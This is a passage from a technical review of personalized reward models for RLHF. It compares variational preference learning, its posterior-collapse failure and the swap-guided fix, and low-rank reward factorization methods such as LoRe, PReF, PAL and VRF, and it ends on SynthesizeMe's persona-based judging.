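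The second term is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the user's distribution is from the prior. With a standard normal prior, each dimension adds

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big).$$

This is zero when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. It is 0.82 when the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The penalty therefore grows as a user vector moves further from the center or becomes more precise. It discourages overfitting and keeps all users' vectors in the same region. That matters if a policy later trains on vectors drawn from the prior, because those vectors should resemble the ones it will receive in use.

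A heavy penalty can remove information about the user from the vector, but setting the penalty's weight, β, to zero gives up its benefits. Poddar and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for Pets and to 0 for UltraFeedback-P, so their UltraFeedback-P results came from training with the likelihood term alone.

### Putting users' rewards on the same scale

Comparisons provide little information about the size of rewards. Only differences between rewards affect choices, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the scale is poorly determined when people choose consistently. If a user always prefers A to B, a reward gap of 5 gives that choice a probability of 99.3%, and a gap of 50 makes it practically certain. The wider gap barely improves the fit to the data, but nothing stops the gap from growing. Poddar and colleagues found that different user vectors led to rewards of very different sizes.

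Differences in reward scale between users cause problems when a single policy, with the user vector as an extra input, trains on everyone's rewards. If one user's rewards run from 0 to 100 and another's from 0 to 1, the first user's rewards can dominate the updates. The differences also make it hard to find cases where users disagree, because their rewards aren't comparable. They don't affect ranking accuracy, because each ranking involves only one user.

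The solution is to replace each raw reward with the probability that the user would prefer that item to others. For an item s and a comparison set C drawn from the data, the new reward is

$$\tilde r(s,z) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{s' \in C} \sigma\big(r(s,z) - r(s',z)\big).$$

Suppose one user has rewards of 0, 5 and 10 for three items, and another has rewards of 0, 50 and 100. If the three items also form the comparison set, both users' new rewards are about 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. Each user's ranking stays the same because every term in the sum rises with r(s, z). The new rewards also keep what can be inferred from the choices about strength of preference. For example, a user who chose less consistently, with raw rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, would get 0.38, 0.50 and 0.62.

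Poddar and colleagues used comparison sets of 1,000 items in their robot experiments. In a maze task, this method worked better than dividing each user's rewards by their maximum. Dividing by the average failed badly.

### What the 2024 experiments found

The robot experiments used simulated annotators with hidden goals. In the maze, an agent had to reach one of two locations, depending on the annotator's favorite color. Policies trained on a global reward model went to the wrong place, while VPL policies did about as well as a policy with access to the true goal. VPL also outperformed the global model when a robot arm had to put a box in the user's preferred spot, and when a household robot had to choose among five places for a bowl. In the bowl task, VPL still did better with 100 simulated users.

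The language experiments measured ranking accuracy. They also included distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of rewards:

| Dataset | Language model | Global reward model | Distributional | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, only pairs that divide users | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | GPT-2 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two user types | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
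| UltraFeedback-P, two user types | Llama2-7b | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four user types | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The perfect score on Pets is less impressive than it looks, because every comparison in the support set is between a dog and a cat, which is the only choice the two types of user disagree on.

The UltraFeedback-P results depend on how Poddar and colleagues selected the pairs. With two types of user, one judging helpfulness and the other honesty, they removed every pair on which the types agreed or were undecided. The two types made opposite choices on all of the roughly 4,000 remaining pairs, so a global reward model is limited to about 50% accuracy. The 29-point lead shows that the encoder could identify a user's type, but it applies only to disputed pairs, and a real chatbot also produces many pairs on which users agree.

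VPL's accuracy on these pairs was close to what a reward model could achieve if users didn't disagree. When Poddar and colleagues trained only on the user type that valued honesty, an ordinary reward model reached 77.0% and VPL 77.2%. VPL still beat the baselines when the researchers introduced errors by reversing a quarter of the test users' support choices, but it fell to the level of the global model when they reversed half, which leaves no information about the user.

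### Posterior collapse

VPL can also fail to personalize at all. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that the scorer sometimes learns to ignore the user vector. The encoder then outputs nearly the same distribution for every user, and the system becomes a global reward model. Researchers already knew of this failure from other models that pair an encoder with a decoder. It is called posterior collapse, where the "posterior" is the distribution q that the encoder infers from the data.

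Collapse tends to sustain itself. Once the scorer's output no longer depends on z, the likelihood term stops training the encoder to distinguish between users, and the divergence penalty is lowest when the encoder outputs the prior.

Kim and Kim suggest two reasons why the scorer ignores the user vector. First, the vector is unreliable early in training because people's choices are noisy and ambiguous, and because it is hard to compress several long texts into one vector. The scorer therefore learns to predict choices without it. Second, the scorer receives the whole prompt and response, which may be enough to predict many choices without information about the user.

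The swap test is one of several checks used to detect collapse. It reverses every choice in a user's support set, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. On Pets, with an encoder built on Llama-3.2-3B, the mean changed sign and the variance stayed about the same, as they should. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, neither changed, which is a sign of collapse. But VPL still averaged 75.3% on Pets with the larger model, compared with 60.7% for the global reward model, so the collapse can't have been complete in every run.

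Another check is to replace the user vector with random noise. If the predicted probability of the user's actual choices barely changes, the scorer isn't using the vector.

Kim and Kim also count active units, the dimensions of the user vector whose mean has a variance above 0.005 across users. If there are no active units, the encoder outputs essentially the same mean for everyone. A high count does not show that the vector helps the scorer.

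VPL had zero active units on UltraFeedback-P with four user types, for both Llama models and all three values of the penalty weight β that Kim and Kim tried. With two types, it had none at the smallest β, 3 × 10⁻⁷, but 88% to 91% of its units were active at 3 × 10⁻⁶. If a heavy penalty were the main cause of inactive units, the smallest β should have left the most units active, so these results suggest the other two causes. VPL's accuracy with two types was nearly the same whether its units were active or not (62.5% and 62.7% with Llama-3.1-8B).

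### Swap-guided preference learning

Kim and Kim's remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), makes the swap test part of training. For every user, the encoder also processes the support set with all the choices reversed.

An added loss encourages the two outputs to mirror each other. If μ and ℓ are the mean and log-variance for the real user, and the subscript "swap" marks those for the imaginary opposite, the loss is

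$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big),$$

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and η balances the two parts. The loss is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same direction. An encoder that gives both users the same nonzero mean incurs the full penalty of 1 on the first part.

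SPL also replaces the normal distribution with a more flexible one, because a single bell-shaped peak may not capture complex preferences. It uses an inverse autoregressive flow, a series of reversible steps that shift and rescale the user vector. The adjustment to each dimension depends on the dimensions before it. To preserve the mirror property, the encoder outputs an additional vector c, which SPL splits into two parts:

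$$c_d = \tfrac{1}{2}(c - c_{\text{swap}}), \qquad c_s = \tfrac{1}{2}(c + c_{\text{swap}}).$$

Reversing the user's choices flips the sign of $c_d$ and leaves $c_s$ unchanged. Each step of the flow uses the first part only for shifting and the second only for scaling:

$$z_k = m_k(z_{k-1}, c_d) + s_k(z_{k-1}, c_s) \odot z_{k-1},$$

where $m_k$ and $s_k$ are small networks and ⊙ multiplies the vectors dimension by dimension. Kim and Kim use two steps, which worked better than one or four.

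SPL's last change is to the scorer. VPL joins the user vector to the response's embedding, and the scorer can learn to ignore the extra inputs. SPL turns the user vector into a scale and a shift for every dimension of the embedding, so the vector can affect everything the scorer receives. The scorer can still learn to leave the embedding unchanged. Kim and Kim intend the vector's effect to shrink when the vector is uncertain.

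They compared the methods using Llama-3.1-8B, with β set to 3 × 10⁻⁶:

| Method | Pets | UltraFeedback-P, two types | UltraFeedback-P, four types | Active units, two types | Active units, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global reward model | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% | – | – |
| VPL | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% | 91% | 0% |
| SPL | 100% | 63.7% | 62.2% | 97% | 96% |

SPL clearly helps when there are four types of user, beating the global model by almost five points. With two types, it leads by only about one point. Training SPL took less than 2% longer than training VPL.

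The flow seems to be the most important part of SPL. With four user types, SPL without the flow had no active units and 56.9% accuracy. The flow alone raised accuracy to 59.1%, and adding either the guidance loss or the new scorer raised it to 62.1%. Using all three gave 62.2%. On Llama-3.2-3B the guidance loss mattered more, since accuracy fell from 61.6% to 58.5% without it. Even then, 79% of the units were active, another sign that active units don't guarantee a useful vector.

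The new scorer matters most when some of users' choices are mistakes. When Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the choices in the four-type data, SPL on the smaller model scored 61.4% with the new scorer and 58.1% with the old one. SPL also needs enough comparisons from each user. With only two to four, it scored 58.1%, compared with 56.9% for the global model.

### Why VPL's lead disappeared

On UltraFeedback-P with two user types, VPL led the global reward model by 29 points in 2024, but by only 0.1 points in Kim and Kim's tests. Collapse can't explain the smaller lead, because 91% of VPL's units were active. A more likely explanation is that Kim and Kim kept the pairs that users agree on.

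They don't mention removing such pairs, and their results imply that they kept them. If two equally common user types agree on a share a of the pairs, a global model can score at most a + (1 − a)/2. The global model scored 62.6%, so the two types must agree on at least 25% of the pairs. The amount of data also suggests that they kept these pairs. Kim and Kim had 27,818 training samples per user type in both the two-type and four-type versions, whereas filtering left Poddar and colleagues with about 4,000 pairs per type in one version and 7,500 in the other.

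Kim and Kim had about 30,800 samples per type, including the test data. If these contained the same 4,000 disputed pairs, only 13% of their samples were disputed. VPL's accuracy on disputed pairs in 2024 was 26 points above chance, which would give it a lead of about 3.4 points over the whole set. If the support set was a random sample from the same data, its eight comparisons would include no disputed pair a third of the time, and the encoder would then have no way to tell the types apart. By this rough calculation, the expected lead would fall to around two points.

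Pairs that users agree on also affect training. On the filtered data, which leaves them out, the scorer can't do better than chance without the user vector, so it has to use the vector. On mixed data, the scorer can improve a great deal from the text alone, which is the second cause of collapse that Kim and Kim give.

The selection of pairs therefore probably explains most, but not all, of the difference between the two papers, which also used different language models and penalty weights. Poddar, Wan and colleagues have released the code that generates the original datasets (*vpl_llm*), so other researchers could run both methods with and without the filter. Anyone who tests a personalized reward model can avoid the problem by reporting accuracy separately for disputed and agreed pairs.

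### Other ways to build the encoder

Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) also report posterior collapse in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*. They study federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central server. Each simulated device held comparisons from the HH-RLHF dataset about either helpfulness or harmlessness. When they adapted VPL to this setting, the user vectors for the two groups remained mixed.

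Koo and colleagues attribute the collapse to the small amount of data on each device. The likelihood term adds up over a user's comparisons, while the penalty applies once per user, so the penalty can dominate when a user has few comparisons. This explanation is compatible with Kim and Kim's results, because collapse can have more than one cause.

Koo and colleagues replace the standard normal prior with a weighted mixture of the distributions inferred on other devices. A user who resembles some of the others then avoids a large penalty, even if they differ from the average. A further loss pulls each user toward one of several prototype vectors at right angles to each other. Koo and colleagues also cap the variance, so that the encoder can't lower the penalty by inferring very wide distributions. For one of their two language models, they hide the model's own prediction half the time during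 training, so the system has to rely on the user vector. The two groups of users then separated clearly. However, Koo and colleagues used two prototypes because they knew there were two groups, and a developer with real users wouldn't know the right number.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, tested VPL on the more varied datasets from the previous section. They used a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and compared VPL with their own method, variational reward factorization (VRF). The table gives accuracy averaged over seen and unseen users:

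| Dataset | Global reward model | VPL | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 90.4% | 86.6% | 95.3% |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 comparisons per seen user | 60.9% | 57.7% | 62.9% |
| PRISM | 60.1% | 59.2% | 61.8% |

VPL did worse than the global model on all three datasets, as it had on most of the simulated robot tasks in Kalra and colleagues' study. Collapse alone should make VPL roughly tie with the global model, so the user vector may have been adding noise or helping the model overfit. VPL's results on filtered data with two user types have not carried over to these datasets.

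VRF's encoder turns each comparison into its own normal distribution, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and combines them by giving more weight to the more certain ones:

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

For example, suppose one comparison gives a mean of 1 with variance 0.25, and another gives a mean of −1 with variance 1. The combined mean is 0.6 and the combined variance is 0.2, which is smaller than either original variance even though the two comparisons point in opposite directions. This is a weakness of the formula, because contradictory evidence should make the system less certain about the user.

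Like Koo and colleagues, Lee and colleagues use a mixture as the prior. Replacing it with a standard normal distribution, which pulls every user toward the same central point, lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 91.7% on PersonalLLM and from 61.8% to 60.2% on PRISM. Removing the divergence penalty lowered accuracy less, to 93.3% on PersonalLLM and 60.8% on PRISM.

The encoder's main practical advantage is speed. Once the language model has processed the support set, VPL takes 0.2 milliseconds to infer a user vector and VRF takes 0.6, while three methods that run an optimization for each user take 83 to 114 milliseconds. VPL passes the user vector to a scorer, whereas VRF converts the user's distribution into weights on reward functions that all users share.

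## Building each user's reward from shared components

People who want different things often judge text by the same qualities. One reader wants a detailed answer and another wants a brief one, but both of them notice the length. Reward factorization relies on this overlap. A network that all users share gives each response several scores, the components, and a user's reward is the weighted sum of those scores:

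$$r(x,y,w_i) = w_{i1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{iB}\,\phi_B(x,y) = w_i^\top \phi(x,y).$$

Here φ is the list of B component scores, and $w_i$ holds user i's weights, which serve as the user vector.

Suppose one component rewards detail and the other rewards brevity. Response A scores 2 points higher than response B on detail and 1 point lower on brevity, so the responses differ by (2, −1). For a user with weights (0.7, 0.3), the reward difference is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1, and the Bradley-Terry model gives a 75% chance that the user chooses A. For a user with weights (0.2, 0.8), the difference is −0.4 and the chance is 40%. The two users share component scores and differ only in their weights.

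In practice nobody names the components in advance. Training finds whatever scores best explain the users' choices.

### Origins in recommender systems

Recommender systems used this idea long before language models did. In collaborative ranking, each user compares a few items, such as films, and the system predicts how that user would rank the rest. In *Preference Completion*, Park, Zhang et al. (2015) describe users' unknown scores for the items as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. They assume that the table has low rank, so a few numbers per user and a few per item can reproduce every entry. With five components, each user and each item needs five numbers, so a table of 1,000 users and 10,000 items, which has 10 million entries, takes only 55,000 numbers to describe. Park et al. credit Rendle et al. and Liu et al. with first applying this approach to pairwise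 comparisons.

Finding the best low-rank table directly is computationally intractable, so the large-scale algorithm alternates between two easier problems. It fits the users' numbers while holding the items' numbers fixed, then does the reverse. The first step splits into a small, separate problem for each user.

Sharing components greatly reduces the number of comparisons each user has to provide. Park and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, r components require about r(1 + items/users) comparisons per user, which is 55 in the example above. Modeling each user alone would take about r comparisons for every item, or 50,000.

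For a language model, an item is a prompt paired with a response. There are too many of these pairs to list in a table, and a newly written response wouldn't be in it. The personalized methods therefore replace the items' stored numbers with a network that computes the component scores from the text.

### Fitting components and weights together

LoRe (short for low-rank reward modeling), from Bose and colleagues, fits the components and the seen users' weights at the same time. It minimizes the usual logistic loss with each user's own reward:

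$$\min_{\phi,\,\{w_i\}} \; \sum_{i} \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D_i} \log\Big(1+e^{-w_i^\top(\phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-))}\Big).$$

$D_i$ is the set of comparisons from user $i$. Dividing by its size gives every user equal influence, however many comparisons they made. Each user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. With a single component, every user's weight is therefore 1, and LoRe becomes a global reward model.

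For a new user, LoRe freezes the components and minimizes the same loss over the weights alone:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D_{\text{new}}} \log\Big(1+e^{-w^\top(\phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-))}\Big).$$

This problem is convex, so an optimizer can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. It is also small, because ten components leave only nine free numbers to estimate for a new user. In LoRe's experiments, a frozen reward model turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and each component is a linear function of them. Fitting a separate linear reward for the new user would therefore mean estimating 4,096 coefficients from a handful of choices. LoRe also has fewer parameters to train. With ten components and 1,000 seen users, it has about 51,000, compared with about 2.4 million for the version of VPL that Bose and colleagues tested.

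They report the following ranking accuracies for unseen users:

| Dataset | Global reward model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 comparisons per seen user | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM result is the least surprising, because the simulated users fit LoRe's assumption exactly. When Bose and colleagues made the simulated users more alike, LoRe's lead shrank from 6.9 points to 3.0. On Reddit TLDR, the lead is 2.4 points and was measured on 20 unseen workers.

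The ten-point lead on PRISM is the most striking because each person supplied fewer than four comparisons on average. LoRe was also 71.0% accurate both for new people and for those in its training data. The lead should be treated with caution, because Lee and colleagues found no lead when they reran LoRe on PRISM.

LoRe's accuracy rose steadily on all three datasets as the support set of data from new users grew, while VPL and PAL barely improved.

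### Letting weights be negative

LoRe's constraint on the weights limits the preferences it can express. In the example with two components, the reward difference is always between −1 and 2, so the predicted chance of choosing A is between 27% and 88%, however strong the user's preference is. If A scored higher on both components, LoRe would predict that every user prefers A. To serve people with opposite tastes, it needs components that reward opposite qualities, such as detail and brevity.

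Two other methods allow weights of any size and either sign: PReF (personalization via reward factorization), from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), and the reward-feature model, from *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025). In both, a single component for detail can serve everyone, because a user who wants brevity gets a negative weight on it. With the components frozen, fitting a new user's weights is ordinary logistic regression.

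This freedom makes training less stable. The model has to learn both the components and the weights, which are multiplied together, so the loss has many local minima. The solution also isn't unique. Doubling every component and halving every weight leaves all the rewards unchanged, and so does mixing the components and adjusting the weights to compensate. The rewards may therefore be accurate even when no single component matches a quality a person could name.

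Shenfeld and colleagues stabilize PReF in two ways. First, they arrange the training choices in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, and use singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the few patterns that best approximate it. These patterns provide the starting values for training. Second, they penalize the squared size of the weights during training to keep them from growing without limit. Results varied more from run to run when they left out either step.

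The SVD step depends on many users having judged the same pairs, which few datasets offer. PRISM doesn't, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play the participants and supply the missing judgments. This gave them 50 judgments per prompt, but the differences between users then partly reflect how a language model simulates people.

A test with 28 volunteers gives PReF some support. Shenfeld and colleagues learned the components from simulated users with traits such as a preference for long or short answers, then fitted each volunteer's weights to 15 comparisons. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalized answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Components learned from simulated users can evidently be useful for real ones. But the test didn't compare personalized answers with answers tailored to other volunteers,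 so some of the advantage may come from changes that most people would like.

Barreto and colleagues tested whether learning the components requires knowing which user made each choice. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length and number of adverbs. Each simulated user either liked or disliked each feature, giving 8,192 possible users. The reward model received only the users' choices and had to learn useful components from them. After adapting to ten comparisons from each of 500 unseen users, a model with 32 components predicted about 70% of their choices.

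For comparison, Barreto and colleagues took a global reward model and refitted only its last layer to each new user. This did no better than the unadapted model, apparently because training on pooled choices had discarded the information that distinguishes one user from another. Training a more flexible network for each user also worked poorly, probably because ten comparisons were too few. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, performed at chance when given the ten comparisons in their prompts.

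### Preferences as distances

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, start from the ideal-point model in psychology. It places people and the things they choose between in the same space, and assumes that people prefer whatever lies closest to their own point. PAL (pluralistic alignment) builds each user's point from K shared prototypes:

$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,p_k, \qquad r(x,y,a_i) = -\lVert f(x,y) - f(a_i)\rVert^2.$$

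All users share the prototypes $p_k$ and the network f, so only the weights have to be learned for a new user. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1, which makes each user's ideal point a weighted average of the prototypes. This version assumes that a user's ideal point is the same for every prompt. A second version lets it vary with the prompt, and scores a response by the inner product of the two vectors instead of the distance between them. Bose and colleagues point out that the second version is a special case of the weighted sum.

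An ideal point naturally represents a preference for a moderate amount of something. Let ℓ be the length of an answer in hundreds of words. A user who wants 200 words has the reward −(ℓ − 2)², which is highest at ℓ = 2. A weighted sum can't represent this preference if ℓ is the only component, because the reward then either always rises or always falls with length.

Adding one component removes the difficulty. The reward expands to −ℓ² + 4ℓ − 4, and the reward for a user who wants 500 words expands to −ℓ² + 10ℓ − 25. The constants cancel when two responses are compared, so the two users share the component −ℓ² and differ only in their weight on ℓ, which is 4 for the first and 10 for the second.

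*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same expansion works in any number of dimensions. The squared distance to a user's point splits into a part common to all users, a part linear in that user's point, and a constant that cancels. The ideal-point and weighted-sum methods are therefore more alike than their formulas suggest.

Canal and colleagues also studied how many comparisons it takes to learn both the ideal points and the measure of distance. In d dimensions, one person alone would have to answer on the order of d² comparisons. If at least about d people share the same measure of distance, each has to answer only on the order of d.

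### When a weighted sum falls short

A component can be any function of the prompt and the response, so components can in principle express most preferences. But training fixes them before a new user arrives. If none of them depends on rhyme, two poems that differ only in rhyme have a component difference of (0, 0). The model then predicts that every user has a 50% chance of preferring either poem, and no number of comparisons from a user who loves rhyme will change that.

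The weights also stay the same from one prompt to the next. Someone may want brief answers about code and detailed ones about medicine. A single component for detail can't represent both preferences, but two components, one for each subject, could. If people's preferences vary independently across ten subjects, each quality needs ten components, and a new user has to supply enough comparisons to fit all their weights. Lee and colleagues leave prompt-dependent weights to future work.

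A user's preference for one quality may depend on another. For example, they may enjoy jokes in short answers but find them tiresome in long ones. A reward that adds separate components for humor and brevity can't represent this preference unless training also produces a component for the combination.

### Keeping uncertainty about the weights

LoRe and PReF give each new user one set of weights, whether it rests on three comparisons or fifty. Variational reward factorization (VRF), the April 2026 method whose encoder appears in the previous section, represents the user by a normal distribution instead. Each component also has a learned normal distribution in the same space. VRF gives a component more weight the closer its distribution is to the user's:

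$$w_{uk} = \frac{e^{-W_{uk}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-W_{uj}/\tau}}, \qquad W_{uk} = \frac{1}{D}\Big(\lVert\mu_u-\mu_k\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma_u-\sigma_k\rVert^2\Big).$$

W is the squared Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, divided by the number of dimensions D. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favor the nearest components. If τ is 1 and the distances to two components are 0.50 and 1.35, the weights are about 0.70 and 0.30.

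The user's uncertainty, $\sigma_u$, changes the weights only to the extent that some components are more spread out than others. If all the components had the same spread, the second term would be the same for each of them and would cancel.

VRF also makes its predictions more cautious when the components disagree. It treats the reward difference as uncertain, with a mean m equal to the weighted average of the component differences and a variance v equal to their weighted variance. The predicted probability is

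$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

In the earlier example, weights of (0.7, 0.3) and component differences of (2, −1) give m = 1.1 and v = 1.89. The chance of choosing A then falls from 75% to 70%. If all the weight is on one component, v is zero and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. During training, pairs with a large v have less effect on the model.

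However, v measures how much the components conflict rather than how little is known about the user. A user who has shown in a hundred comparisons that they value both detail and brevity gets the same discount as a new user with the same estimated weights.

VRF still outperforms the global reward model when only unseen users are counted. Its lead is 4.6 points for the most diverse PersonalLLM users, but only 2.0 on Reddit TLDR with 150 comparisons per seen user and 1.4 on PRISM.

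On PRISM, VRF's probabilities are better calibrated than the global model's, meaning that choices VRF rates as 70% likely happen closer to 70% of the time. Its average calibration error there is 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the global model. On Reddit TLDR, VRF's error is lower with 100 comparisons per seen user (7.6 versus 13.5) but slightly higher with 150 (12.2 versus 11.6).

Splitting the reward into components doesn't guarantee an improvement over a global model, because the result also depends on how the components are trained. VRF uses a separate loss to push the components' distributions apart so that they don't all learn the same thing. Removing only this loss lowered average accuracy on PRISM to 58.2%, almost two points below the global model's. Replacing the cautious probability with the ordinary Bradley-Terry one had the same effect.

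### Choosing the number of components

More components can represent finer differences between people, but they also require more data from each new user. Barreto and colleagues warn that with far too many components, the model may turn into a separate reward model for each training user, with nothing shared that could be applied to a new user.

Researchers usually choose the number of components by training models with different numbers and keeping the one with the best held-out accuracy. Bose and colleagues searched between 2 and 50. The held-out data should come from users who were not in the training data, with support sets as small as those the system will have in use. Accuracy on training users can keep improving as components are added, even after the additional components stop helping with new users.

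A quicker way to choose the number of components is to apply SVD to PReF's table of choices, which ranks the patterns in the table by how much of the variation each one explains. These values typically drop steeply and then level off, and the bend, or elbow, suggests where the remaining patterns are mostly noise. On PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues found that using more than six components improved accuracy little when each new user supplied 40 comparisons, and the elbow was in about the same place. Language models supplied many of those judgments, so six may not be the right number for real participants.

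Other studies arrived at different numbers of components. VRF did best with 8 on PersonalLLM and Reddit TLDR and 12 on PRISM, and slightly worse with more. Barreto and colleagues needed at least 32 to keep the diversity of their simulated users from reducing accuracy, even though only 13 features determined those users' choices. A learned component doesn't have to correspond to one real feature, so the number of underlying tastes is at best a rough guide to how many components are needed.

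Extra components sometimes barely improve accuracy. When Chen and colleagues applied PAL to the Reddit summaries, accuracy for seen users was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues suggest that the workers had little room to differ, because they followed a strict rubric and the researchers kept only workers who agreed with them. LoRe's modest gain on data from the same source suggests that some differences remained. But on simulated users with up to six distinct interests, PAL's accuracy for seen users approached 100% once the number of prototypes matched the number of interests.

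### Whether the training users are diverse enough

Collecting more comparisons from the same people can't make up for having too few people. Barreto and colleagues show this with a bound on the gap between a model's average loss in training and its true average loss across the population. For m raters who each make n comparisons, the gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right], \qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

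with probability at least 1 − δ. $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of the loss within one rater's comparisons, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss from rater to rater. The loss has been rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

With variances of 0.04 and 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.043 for 100 raters making 100 comparisons each. If the same raters made infinitely many comparisons, it would fall only to 0.042. With 1,000 raters making ten comparisons each, the same total as in the first case, it is 0.011.

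A developer training a factorized reward should recruit as many raters as possible while still collecting enough comparisons from each to estimate their weights. The formula alone favors one comparison per rater, but one comparison gives almost no information about that rater's weights.

Users must also differ enough that their weights cover every direction in the space of components that could change which response is best for someone. Kang (2026) studies this condition in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* and calls it decision-relevant user diversity.

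Suppose every training user has the weights (0.7, 0.3). If the components for responses A and B differ by (2, −1), the reward difference is 1.1 for all of these users. It would also be 1.1 if the components differed by (1.1, 1.1), so the training data can't be used to tell which set of components is right. For a new user with weights (0.2, 0.8), the first set gives a 40% chance of choosing A and the second gives 75%. Including some training users with different weights would make it possible to distinguish the two sets.

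A simple way to satisfy the condition is for the users' weight vectors to span the whole space, so that every direction affects at least one user's reward. Kang measures success by regret, the reward that users lose when the system's top-ranked response isn't their best one. If the condition holds, a learner that repeatedly fits the data and acts on its current estimate has total regret that never exceeds a fixed limit, however long it runs. Kang shows that if the condition fails, worst-case regret for a broad class of learners grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

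There is some reason to doubt that diversity is necessary. Kang assumes a finite set of returning users, each with a best response that beats all the others by a fixed margin. In the example, both sets of components give the returning users the same rewards, and therefore the same best responses. Because of the margin, any two models that assign these users nearly identical weights and rewards must also agree on their best responses. This appears to rule out the case in which the diversity condition fails. The paper's theorem for learning from a fixed dataset reaches its guarantee under the same assumptions without requiring diversity. The main simulation doesn't show whether diversity is necessary, since its ten users satisfied the condition. Almost all of their regret came early in the run, as the theory predicts.

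Diversity matters most for new users, whom these theorems don't cover. Developers can at least check whether the training users' weights span the space, which is impossible with fewer users than components. By this standard, the 20 seen workers in Reddit TLDR can support at most 20 components, although the search for LoRe's best number of components went up to 50.

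## Describing a user's preferences in words

The weights that LoRe or PReF fits to a new user can predict choices, but they mean little to the user. A written description, such as "prefers brief answers and wants a worked example", serves the same purpose in ordinary language. A reward model can take the description as input along with the prompt and the response. A judging language model, which is a general-purpose model that developers prompt to pick the response a user would prefer, can also take it as input.

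A language model can already interpret a word like "brief", but it would have to learn from comparisons what each number in a user vector means. Finding the right description is the hard part, because several descriptions usually fit the same few choices.

### When a description fits for the wrong reason

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) report a mistaken summary in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. On Pets, where each simulated user likes texts about one kind of animal, a language model summarized one user's choices as a taste for "short, factual information" and never mentioned the animal.

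Suppose this user likes cats, and the cat text happened to be the shorter one in three past comparisons. "Prefers cats" and "prefers short texts" both explain all three choices. A held-out comparison between a long text about cats and a short text about dogs can distinguish them. If the user picks the cat text, "prefers short texts" made the wrong prediction. Another pair in which the cat text was shorter would not have shown this, since both descriptions predict the same choice.

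Such coincidences are common when there are few comparisons. If an irrelevant feature varies at random between the two texts in each pair, it lines up with all three choices, or against all three, 25% of the time. With six such features, the chance that at least one does so is 82%. With ten comparisons instead of three, that chance falls to about 1%.

### Testing the reasons: SynthesizeMe

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues made held-out choices part of the method they introduced in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. SynthesizeMe divides a user's support set into training and validation comparisons, then works in four steps:

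1. **Propose reasons.** A language model sees a prompt and two responses, but not the user's choice. It speculates about what the user might want and predicts the choice. SynthesizeMe discards the reasoning if the prediction is wrong.
2. **Keep the reasons that predict other choices.** SynthesizeMe repeats the first step ten times on random subsets of the training comparisons. It keeps the set of reasons that best helps the model predict the validation choices.
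3. **Write a persona.** The model turns the surviving reasons and choices into a short description of the user.
4. **Select examples.** With the persona in the prompt, SynthesizeMe runs another ten trials and keeps the past comparisons that help most on the validation choices.

The persona and examples then go into the judge's prompt, and no parameters change for the new user.

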